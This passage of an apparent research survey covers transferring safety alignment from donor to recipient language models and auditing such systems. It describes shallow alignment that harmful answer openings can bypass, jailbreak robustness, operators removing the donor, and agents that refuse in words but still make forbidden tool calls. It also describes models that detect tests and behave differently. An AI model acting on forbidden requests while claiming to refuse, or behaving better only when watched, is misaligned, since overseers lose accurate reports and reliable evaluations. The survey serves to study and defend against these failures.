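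| Answering medical questions | 0.44, 11% | 0.18, 91% | 0.42, 99% |

RESTA did much better with Qwen2.5 7B. On news articles, for example, it raised refusals from 9% to 99% without reducing accuracy. The full safety vector therefore does not always do damage, and the advantage of the low-rank version depends on the model.

In another experiment, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues created a donor by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to resist jailbreaks. This raised its AdvBench refusals from 87% to 98% but cut its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 68.3% to 20.0%. They then added only the low-rank part of the resulting weight change to the original model. Refusals again reached 98%, and the reasoning score was 68.5%, close to the original model's.

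### Does safety have its own subspace?

LSSF's explanation is that safety occupies a stable subspace, separate from general abilities. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues had already tested that idea on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) and found no such subspace. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of an aligned version and took the strongest directions of the difference as the candidate safety subspace. They also tried versions tuned only for safety.

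| Test | Expected if safety were separate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the part of a mathematics or harmful fine-tune that lies in the candidate subspace | The subspace matters mainly for harmful behaviour | It strengthened both mathematics and harmfulness more than random directions did |
| Train on mathematics mixed with harmful examples, then remove the part in the subspace | Harmfulness falls more than accuracy | Both fell, and accuracy fell faster than with random directions |
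| Compare the main directions of mathematics, harmful and alignment changes | Harmful and alignment changes overlap most | Mathematics and harmful changes overlapped most |
| Compare activations for useful prompts and two sets of harmful prompts | The harmful sets overlap most with each other | Harmful and useful prompts sometimes overlapped more |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are important for learning in general, and that filtering out harmful changes will also remove useful ones. Their findings are strong evidence against using the main directions of an alignment update as a safety filter. In some models, though, harmful fine-tuning produced little harmfulness to test. On a scale from 1 to 5, it raised the harmfulness score of Qwen2.5 1.5B only from 1.55 to 2.09, compared with a rise from 2.80 to 4.07 for Llama 3.2 1B.

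The result doesn't rule out repairs that add a safety vector. A repair needs to improve safety with acceptable side effects, and the vector it adds can share directions with other abilities. LSSF also finds its subspace differently, from a model's outputs while it refuses requests, so the first three tests did not examine the same directions as LSSF.

LSSF's results do not prove that its subspace is specific to safety. LSSF selects the directions that vary most during refusals, and some of those probably matter for all text. The projection also makes the edit smaller, which alone could protect other abilities. Comparing it with a random projection of the same rank would help to separate these explanations.

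The overlap in activations is also compatible with the result described earlier, that probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Two groups of activations can vary along the same main directions and still have different averages. A probe or steering vector can use that difference even if neither group has its own subspace.

Later papers partly accept the objection and look for better coordinates. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. It proves, under its assumptions, that a safety subspace can be recovered with arbitrarily small error from these features, but not from the original activations. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites the finding that safety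 and usefulness overlap, and rewrites the weights in a form that separates the two better. Its method is meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning, so it doesn't offer a way to transfer safety afterwards.

### How does a weight edit compare with guidance at run time?

Adding the vector doesn't slow down generation or use extra memory, whereas proxy-tuning must run extra models for every token. The work comes beforehand, when the operator trains the harmful copy and finds a suitable strength for the vector. The same safety vector can then repair many specialist models built from the same base model.

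The disadvantage is that the edit affects every request. InferAligner's gate leaves the recipient unchanged when a request seems harmless, and an operator can change the strength of proxy-tuning from one request to the next. With a weight edit, one strength has to suit both a harmful request and a difficult coding problem. The operator can undo the edit by subtracting the vector, but using different strengths for different requests requires keeping several versions of the model or changing its weights between requests. Safety Arithmetic partly avoids this problem because, although its weight edit is fixed, the operator can adjust its steering vector or switch it off while the model runs.

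## How robust is transferred alignment?

A donor model can transfer only what it learned in its own training, so the robustness of transferred alignment depends first on what safety training changes in a model. In the models that researchers have studied most closely, safety training mainly changes how an answer begins.

### How deep does safety training go?

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Using 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, they measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions at each position in the answer. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

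The chat models' refusals also began in very similar ways. Llama started 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers gave the base models an opening like this, most of the harmful answers disappeared.

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
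| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model has seen many refusals in its pretraining data and can continue one without any safety training. Chat models likewise tend to continue harmful text. When an answer already contained five harmful tokens, Llama's chat version went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time, compared with 57.0% for 40 harmful tokens.

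Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain why training would have this effect in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Supervised fine-tuning tries to reduce −log p for each token of an example refusal, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient with respect to the token's logit is p − 1, so training raises the logit most strongly for tokens the model gave a low probability. If a base model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.02 at the start of an answer, the gradient has a size of 0.98. Once the answer reads "I cannot fulfill your", the model might give "request" a probability of 0.95, which reduces the gradient's size to 0.05.

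Measurements on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B partly support this account. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few tokens, in both refusals and harmful answers. But Lyu and colleagues prove their result for a model that becomes almost certain of each token, while they treat probabilities of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language, so their proof describes a tendency. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow alignment to a training signal that weakens later in the answer. Qi and colleagues point to the training data, which rarely include an answer that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal.

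To fix this, they trained Llama's chat version on 256 harmful requests, and in half of the training cases the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The training reduced the rate of harmful continuations from 42.1% to 2.8% when the answer began with five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it began with 40. The model's win rate on open-ended instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

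Another experiment limited how much fine-tuning could change the model's predictions for the first five tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the limit, the rate was 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. This is further evidence that much of the model's safety depended on those tokens.

Later tests found that the deeper training works less well as the harmful text gets longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, gave models much longer harmful passages to continue. Models with the deeper training refused only about 40% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, though the original models almost never refused at that point.

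Other training methods produce deeper alignment. Between tokens 20 and 100, the method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard direct preference optimisation. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before deciding how to respond, and most of the change from safety training appears around that decision. Shallow alignment therefore seems to be a result of common training methods rather than inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also warns that the evidence covers selected models and does not show that safety as a whole is just an added filter.

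### Why do short interventions work, and when do they fail?

Shallow alignment explains why a donor can have a large effect with only a few tokens. If the donor supplies the start of a refusal, the recipient can usually write the rest. This fits the AlignBeam result in which blending three tokens produced most of the gain, and the similar success of a fixed refusal opening without a donor.

It also suggests that guidance will be weak once a harmful answer is under way, even if the donor keeps running. The small pair in Liu and colleagues' proxy-tuning experiments, Llama 2 7B and its chat version, is one that Qi and colleagues measured. Late in a harmful answer, the two models make similar predictions, so the offset is nearly the same for every likely token. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the large model continues much as it would alone. Liu and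 colleagues did not test answers that had already turned harmful, so this prediction still needs a direct test.

Nudging has a related problem because it relies on the recipient being uncertain. Lyu and colleagues found that models become more confident once an answer has taken a harmful or harmless direction, so the donor would have fewer chances to correct a harmful answer once it is under way. AlignBeam guides only the opening, so it cannot respond to later text.

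Steering can act on every token, but a gate that checks only the request may miss a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues found that activations just after the prompt did not separate harmful conversations from harmless ones well. Cao and colleagues had reported near-perfect separation. The results probably differ because many of the harmful conversations in Zhang and colleagues' data came from WildJailbreak, where requests are worded to hide their purpose.

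The researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of the answer and applied a linear probe to the activations there. Measured this way, the separation improved as the answer grew. With this check, models stopped nearly 100% of harmful answers, even after 2,500 tokens, and almost never stopped harmless ones. The method uses no donor, but a transfer method could use a similar check to bring the donor back partway through an answer.

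### Does refusing in words carry over to safe actions?

Most transfer experiments measure what a model writes to a user. When a model works as an agent, using other software to complete tasks, it may refuse a request in writing but still carry it out through tool calls.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested this with six models current in February 2026. Each model had simulated tools in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. Users asked for things the model should not do, such as retrieving patient records, sometimes with a jailbreak. Fixed rules checked every tool call, and a text search looked for refusals in the final message. The study repeated the scenarios with a neutral system prompt, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use, producing 17,420 usable runs.

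The table gives percentages of the runs with forbidden requests.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | Refusal plus forbidden call, neutral prompt | Refusal plus forbidden call, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
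| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% | 4% |

Even with the safety prompt, models refused in words but also made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. The share can be much higher among refusals alone. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused.

Because the text search covered only the message after the last tool call, these figures may include runs in which a model retrieved the data, recognised the problem and only then declined to pass the data on. That would still be a failure if the call itself did damage, such as deleting a file. The scores also partly reflect how often each model uses tools. Claude made no calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

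Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, found a larger contrast in simulated financial transactions. Two models followed every rule when they could only write text, but broke the same rules in up to 85% of cases when they had tools.

In the study most relevant to transfer, *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool for reading it. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their calls to the tool. A model could also be unsafe without calling the tool. Mistral 7B opened the page for only 7.8% of the requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2%, mostly from what it had learned in training.

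Nawal and colleagues then tested whether text refusal could be used to control tool calls. They computed a refusal direction from conversations without tools and steered the models along it. Compared with steering along a random direction, steering along this one reduced harmful calls by 71 percentage points in Mistral Nemo, 33 in Hermes 3 and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but increased them by 12 in Qwen2.5 7B. The controls for the other three models left no room to measure a useful effect.

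Training the models on written refusals also had mixed results. Harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 points in three models, which still made at least 95% of the harmless calls. In the other four, the training disrupted ordinary tool use, so a fall in harmful calls would prove little. Each result comes from a single training run.

A donor that transfers refusals in text may make an agent safer, but an operator would have to measure the agent's tool calls to know. Methods that guide the opening of an answer have a further problem if the recipient makes a tool call before it writes anything to the user. The donor must then predict a safe action, because a refusal after the call comes too late. PRISM avoids this problem by steering against unsafe calls directly.

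Evidence from longer tasks is lacking. Chawla and colleagues tested single requests of at most 200 tokens, and the PRISM experiments recorded tool calls without executing them, so neither followed an agent through a series of actions and their results. The experiments that transferred long reasoning did not measure safety. Zhang and colleagues included reasoning models in their tests without a donor. Asking these models to judge their own answers worked poorly, but the probe worked about as well as on other models.

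### Can a weak donor recognise harm it doesn't understand?

Small donors take little compute to run, but they contain less knowledge than the models they guide. Suppose a user asks a medical model to recommend two drugs that are dangerous together. A donor that hasn't learned about the interaction may treat this as an ordinary question. In proxy-tuning, the small aligned model and its base version would then make similar predictions, and the offset would have almost no effect. Donors may therefore fail on requests that need expert knowledge, where a strong recipient could do the most harm.

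*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* makes a version of this argument about specialist models. It defines a position as hard for the donor when the donor gives the specialist's preferred token a much lower probability than the specialist does. The donor's probability may be low because the token is unsafe or because the donor lacks knowledge of the subject, and we can't tell which from the probabilities alone.

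The usual reply is that recognising a harmful request can be easier than fulfilling it. Someone who cannot write a computer virus can still recognise a request for one. Nawal and colleagues provide some indirect support. Replacing the requested action with neutral wording changed the rate of tool calls by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for replacing the harmful topic. Six of the seven models also opened the page almost every time the user raised the same topic for a protective or educational purpose. Models with 3 to 12 billion parameters therefore respond to what a user wants to do, which is often clear from everyday language. However, the rewritten requests also differed in wording and naturalness, so the 19 points do not measure recognition of harm alone.

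Small safety classifiers provide more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them on requests paired with the first 500 tokens of harmful answers. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, caught 91% to 95%, depending on the dataset, and IBM's Granite Guardian, with 8 billion, caught 96% to 100%. This was easier than a donor's usual task, because the classifiers could already read harmful text. Llama Guard also wrongly flagged 13.2% of a set of general knowledge questions.

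AlignBeam's medical test comes closer to the situation in the argument. Chawla and colleagues used a general 3-billion-parameter donor to guide an 8-billion-parameter medical model on 900 harmful medical requests, on subjects such as prescription misuse and dangerous diets. The share of answers that Llama Guard judged safe rose from 77.3% to 96.8%, so a donor without medical training was evidently good enough for most of these requests. Donor quality still matters, since AlignBeam worked much less well with its smallest donor. The cause may be that donor's size or its poorer judgement of requests.

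The evidence favours the reply for requests whose purpose is plain, the kind most benchmarks contain. We can infer little from it about requests that only an expert would recognise as dangerous. Testing the reply on those would require a set of such requests, a recipient that can fulfil them and several donors with different levels of knowledge.

Some methods reduce the problem by using the recipient's own activations to detect harmful requests. InferAligner's gate and CREST's threat score both do this, so the donor needs to supply only a general direction towards refusal. But this works only if the recipient's activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after its own training.

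### How reliably do steering vectors work?

A steering vector can have a strong average effect and still fail on many individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied 36 behaviours in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, using questions with two possible answers. Earlier work had found that steering changed some behaviours reliably and others hardly at all, and that it sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect on individual prompts.

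Braun found two signs that a steering vector will be reliable. One is agreement among the examples used to make it. Each pair of examples gives a difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. The differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) have the same average, but each has a similarity of only 0.6 with it. A steering vector made from the second set describes its examples less well, so it is likely to be less reliable.

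The other sign is how well the vector separates examples that show the behaviour from those that don't. An operator can check both before using a vector. Changing the wording of the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so better wording alone may not help when a behaviour is hard to steer reliably.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader comparison of 23 methods on two Gemma 2 chat models. It tried to make the models express each of up to 500 concepts, and measured the side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety. Any activation-steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects. On the 9-billion-parameter model, one of the strongest methods raised expression of the concept by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but the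 model's other scores worsened by an average of 0.12 after scaling.

Steering often still worked when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, but the side effects grew, and answers became less fluent and less relevant to the question. These experiments tested concepts, not refusals, and both models had already learned to follow prompts. A base model, which often ignores a safety prompt, might benefit more from steering.

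Methods that choose when to steer can also steer at the wrong time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that acts only when an activation falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. In Llama 3.3 70B, activations from ordinary text often fell on that side too, so the method steered harmless answers, and accuracy on a general knowledge test dropped by 16 points. The same method did little damage with a vector for compassion.

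A vector can weaken a model's safety without noticeably reducing its ability, so high task accuracy is weak evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering models towards various behaviours made jailbreaks more successful, although scores on two knowledge tests typically changed by less than five points.

The choice of steering strength can make results look better than they would be in use. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) avoids this by choosing one strength on separate data and keeping it for every later test, including those under altered conditions. Operators would face much the same constraint because they can't retune the vector for each new prompt. Vectors from a donor model probably need even more testing than the ones in these studies, which were taken from the steered model or trained on it.

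### Which threats have researchers tested?

The mildest threat to transferred alignment is an ordinary change of input, such as a new language, a longer conversation or an unfamiliar subject. The safety vector that Bhardwaj and colleagues made from English data also reduced harmful answers in Vietnamese, but less completely. AlignBeam raised the average refusal rate from 19.0% to 72.3% on HarmBench requests that come with a passage of background text. That set has only 62 requests, and for Llama 3.1 8B the result ranged from 64.5% to 79.0% across three runs that differed only in random seed. Long conversations have been tested little, because most of the experiments use fixed sets of single requests.

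A hostile user searches for inputs that get past the safeguards. InferAligner did well against ten known kinds of deceptive prompt, while AlignBeam did poorly on WildJailbreak. Both tests used prompts written in advance, but a hostile user would learn from each refusal and try again, possibly over many turns, and could target weaknesses specific to the transfer method. Chawla and colleagues exclude such adaptive and multi-turn attempts from their evaluation, and the CREST experiments did not include adversarial prompts. High refusal rates in these studies are therefore weak evidence of protection against a skilled attacker.

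A hostile operator controls the software that combines the models, and can turn the donor off, reduce its influence or replace it. Transferred alignment therefore offers no protection unless someone else controls the system. Logit arithmetic can also be used to undermine safety. Refusal benchmarks cannot measure the threat from a hostile operator, because they only test cases where the operator wants the method to work. Even an honest operator depends on the donor's quality, and Chawla and colleagues warn that a misaligned donor could steer a recipient towards harm.

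## Can transferred alignment be audited?

An auditor has to test whether the donor and recipient are safe together, and check that the operator is still running the system that passed the test.

### Why test the combined system?

Two models that each refuse a harmful request can comply when combined. In this invented example, each model picks its most likely first token.

| First token | Recipient | Donor | Equal blend |
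|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 40% | 25% | 32.5% |
| "I" (as in "I can't") | 25% | 40% | 32.5% |
| "Sure" | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The recipient on its own starts with "Sorry", and the donor on its own starts with "I". The blend starts with "Sure", because the two models prefer different wordings of a refusal. Something similar may happen in practice. AlignBeam made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct perform worse on disguised harmful requests, although donor and recipient were both aligned chat models. Gan and colleagues also found that the same recipient could do well or badly depending on its donor, so a result for one pair is weak evidence about another.

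A new version of either model or a new coefficient makes a different system, so earlier test results are only a guide. The same is true after a change of tokenizer, which can matter because AlignBeam drops any donor token that the recipient's tokenizer splits. It is also true after compressing the weights. Bonás and colleagues made 4-bit copies of their models partly because compression can expose unsafe tool calls that are rare in the original.

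### What should the operator record?

An auditor needs enough detail to rebuild the system and repeat the tests.

| Part of the system | What to record |
|---|---|
| Models | A cryptographic hash of each model's weights, and their numerical precision |
| Text handling | Tokenizers, chat formats and system prompts, including any prompt that only the donor receives |
| Combination | The code, coefficients and thresholds, and any layers, vectors or maps between models |
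| Generation | Temperature, other sampling settings, length limits and random seeds |
| Tests | The prompts, every raw answer, the judge and its instructions, and any missing labels |
| Tuning | Which data the developers used to choose each setting |

The last row matters because choosing settings on the test prompts makes a system look safer than it is. Bonás and colleagues used 35 scenarios to compute their directions, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the steering strength and 40 for the final test. They kept related requests and translations in the same group so no near-copy of a test request could influence the settings. When a judge gave no valid label, they left the response unlabelled instead of counting it as safe.

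### What can an auditor see that ordinary training hides?

Fine-tuning spreads its effects over billions of weights, and a tuned model's answer doesn't show what the original model would have predicted. An auditor who has both versions can compare them, but developers don't always release the original. A transfer method that acts at inference time needs the unmodified recipient model anyway, so the operator can log each change to its predictions as it happens.

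With proxy-tuning, the log can record each token's probability before and after the offset. In the earlier worked example, it would show "Sorry" rising from 14% to 86%. With nudging, the log can mark every word the donor wrote. With steering, it can list the altered layers, the size of the added vector and whether the gate opened. The auditor can then calculate where in the answer the donor intervened and how often. Frequent intervention can be a sign of a poor match.

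These logs record the recipient's prediction given the text so far, which already includes the donor's earlier choices. To see what the recipient would have written alone, the auditor has to run it separately.

Even when a change is visible, an auditor may not know its cause. The donor may have raised the probability of "Sorry" because the request had a dangerous purpose, or because it contained the word "kill". The log entry would be the same in both cases, but a donor that reacts to the word would also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. An auditor can distinguish these causes by rewording a request while keeping its purpose, and then changing the purpose while keeping most of the words.

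Steering has the same problem. An operator can publish the exact vector and call it a safety direction, but that name is a hypothesis about what the vector does. Auditors can test the hypothesis by comparing the vector's effects with those of control directions, like the ones in the PRISM experiments.

### Which comparisons should an auditor demand?

| Comparison | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
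| The recipient alone and the donor alone | Whether combining the models helps |
| The donor's unaligned base version | How much of the gain comes from the donor's alignment |
| A random direction of the same length, and one from shuffled labels | Whether the steering direction's content matters |
| A safety prompt or fixed refusal opening | Whether the donor is better than a cheaper method |
| Harmless requests on similar subjects | Whether the system judges requests or refuses whole topics |
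| A second judge and some human checks | Whether the result depends on the scoring method |

The unaligned donor is especially informative, as it was for AlignBeam, where the donor's alignment explained only part of the gain.

Whether an audit finds anything can depend on the scoring method. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests with four kinds of added context, such as a statement that the situation was hypothetical. A keyword search found a statistically significant change in compliance in 1 of the 140 comparisons with the original requests, while a language model acting as judge found such changes in 21.

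### How many tests are enough?

A few probes can distinguish a working donor from a missing one. Suppose a system refuses 94% of harmful probes with its donor and 17.5% without it, which is close to AlignBeam's result for the base Llama 3.1 8B. An auditor sends 10 independent probes and passes the system if it refuses at least 7. If p is the refusal rate, the chance of passing is

Σₖ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 10,

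where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k probes the system refuses.

| Share of requests on which the donor runs | Refusal rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 86.4% | 96% |
| Half | 55.8% | 28% |
| None | 17.5% | 0.04% |

The test would almost always catch an operator who had removed the donor, but rarely one who skipped it on a tenth of requests to save money. The auditor would need about 80 probes, at a 5% false-alarm rate, to catch the second operator roughly four times in five.

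Refusals also don't show which system produced them. Chawla and colleagues tried a fixed refusal opening that uses no donor, and it would easily pass this test.

Ruling out rare failures takes thousands of tests. If a system fails on 0.1% of harmful requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is 0.999ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 2,995, so an auditor needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If one test fails, the auditor needs about 4,700 in total. A system that passes could still give nearly 1,000 harmful answers per million harmful requests.

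The calculation assumes that the auditor draws the probes at random from the requests of interest, so 50 rewordings of one request provide much less information than 50 separate requests. The bound also doesn't hold against an attacker who searches for failures.

### Can text alone reveal which system is running?

An outsider usually sees only the text that a service returns, and the service may not be running the model it advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial resellers of commercial models. Of 24 model endpoints, 11 failed a test that compared their answers with the claimed model's characteristic responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores also differed from the official ones, in one case by nearly a factor of two, so anyone who runs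 a safety test through a reseller may be testing the wrong model.

If the auditor can run the declared model, a statistical test can compare its answers with the service's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send both the same prompts several times and count the positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

(average matches within the reference) + (average matches within the service) − 2 × (average matches between them).

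If two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two service answers also match at 12, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. A program can test whether chance could explain this distance by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating it each time.

With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks, at a 5% false-alarm rate. It could also detect light fine-tuning, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from Meta's released weights.

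A provider can hide a change to a model by using the changed version for only some answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed model, the test did no better than chance. They also point out that a provider could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the original model.

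Honest providers use different settings, which makes small substitutions harder to detect. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address this by scoring how unusual each answer is for the claimed model. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. The score for an answer is

z = Σ (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance of surprisal),

where the sums run over its tokens. A program then finds the sampling temperature that brings the scores for the whole batch closest to balancing out, which allows for honest differences in settings. It counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the service if there are more of them than honest settings would usually produce.

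On 26 apparently honest endpoints, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a provider replaced 10% of its answers, the test used 200 requests and detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Gao and colleagues' method, adapted to allow for the same honest variation, detected none of these substitutions in the short-answer settings where Mei and colleagues compared the two methods.

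The newer test still has gaps. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when the older release wrote a quarter of the answers. Services with 4-bit weights usually passed audits with short answers. A service that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, so a failure doesn't prove dishonesty.

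All these experiments audited single models. To audit a transfer method, the auditor would have to run the declared donor, recipient and combining code as the reference. Mei and colleagues' score also needs a probability for every token, which proxy-tuning provides. Weak-to-strong search does not, because it chooses between finished pieces of text. Gao and colleagues' test needs only samples, so it could work for both methods.

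An audit of InferAligner must also include prompts that open its gate, because if the gate stays closed, no test could reveal that the operator had removed the donor's vector. But these prompts are easier for a dishonest operator to recognise as an audit.

A cooperative operator can make checking easier by sharing the random seed used to choose tokens. *DiFR* (2025) explains that a shared seed makes generation nearly deterministic, so a different system has far fewer ways to produce an acceptable answer.

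### What can attested hardware prove?

Attested hardware offers stronger evidence than text. It runs a program in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the machine's owner cannot normally read or change. Checking an answer takes four steps:

1. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code.
2. The program produces an answer and a hash of the request and answer together.
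3. The hardware signs a statement containing both hashes, using a key that the manufacturer or cloud company vouches for.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the published code and the text received.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* to prove that an agent's answer had passed through a declared safety filter. They altered the filter's code 10 times, and the signed statement and the answer 100 times each, and the check caught every change. Generating answers and running the filter took 25% to 38% longer than on ordinary machines.

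The same approach could show that a donor took part in writing an answer, but the hash would have to cover the whole system. Jin and colleagues deliberately left the developer's agent out of the hash to keep the agent private. An operator who left out the recipient could swap in a different one and still pass the check. Their program also called the filter model through an outside service, so the hardware could verify the call but not the weights used to answer it.

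Proof that a component ran doesn't show how well it works. The safety filter Llama Guard 3, for example, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in one test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs the safety benchmark itself inside attested hardware and publishes the signed results, which users can match to the model they are using. For transferred alignment, this would tie test scores to one exact combination of donor, recipient and settings.

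Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Cai and colleagues measured a 2.9% loss of throughput on an Nvidia H100 serving 64 requests at once, and 15.4% with one. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured losses of 1% to 3% on newer chips with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with poorly configured software. Both are employed by a company in this field, and they did not test whether the protection works.

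Few commercial services offer attestation. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon rent out suitable hardware but don't provide attestation through their main model services. It estimates that providers could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years.

Physical access is a more basic weakness. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine could read data passing between its processor and memory. Intel (2025) responded that such attacks remain outside the scope of its protection. *πCreds* (2026) notes that attackers can extract the signing key this way, which makes the signed statements worthless. Attestation is therefore more convincing when the operator rents machines from a cloud company than when it owns them, though the auditor must then trust that company's physical security.

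Logs need protection too, because an operator could keep two and show the auditor only the clean one. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, point out that both log services could pass attestation. Their system records when user data leaves a protected service. It ties each running copy of the service to one log and makes an entry before any data leaves. This made an agent's tasks take about 0.4% longer. A log of donor interventions could use the same design, though logging every token would create many more entries.

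### What if a model notices the test?

Even a verified system may behave differently when a request looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

A model's activations can also distinguish tests from ordinary conversations without its answers mentioning the difference. Heidari and colleagues fitted probes to the activations of six open-weight models with up to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer, every probe separated test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUC above 0.7. Yet a judge found no sign that the model had recognized a test in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The probe's score for a prompt also poorly predicted whether the model would mention a test. In four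 of the six models, it correlated with such mentions no better than a random direction did. An auditor who searches answers for remarks about testing would therefore miss most of what the probes detect.

Some of this apparent awareness is only sensitivity to format. Nayan and colleagues found that 24 of 37 open models could tell test transcripts from real ones better than chance. But when they varied format and purpose separately, the AUC of Gemma 2 9B's chat version fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance.

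It is also uncertain how much expecting a test changes a model's behaviour. Telling models that a grader would assess the answer cut average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling them that the situation was real cut it to 12.2%, so the drop doesn't show that models behave better only when they expect a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did.

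The donor may be better than the recipient at detecting when it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved test detection more reliably than larger model size did, and donors have had that tuning while many recipients have not. A donor that is more cautious during tests could make the combined system look safer than it is in use. Nobody appears to have measured this, but an auditor could compare the donor's logged interventions on test prompts with those on similar requests from real users.

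Auditors who can change a model's activations could also adjust them so that the model behaves during tests as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers did this to a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. With a steered recipient, however, the adjustment could interfere with the donor's vector, so auditors would also need to check that the vector still had its usual effect.

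## What does this imply for releasing open-weight models?

People who download a model's weights decide what to run alongside it. A developer can publish a donor, recommend it and even package it with the recipient, but can't make anyone use it. Transfer methods therefore help people who want a safer model, but can't restrain anyone who chooses to run the recipient without the donor.

### Who controls a model after release?

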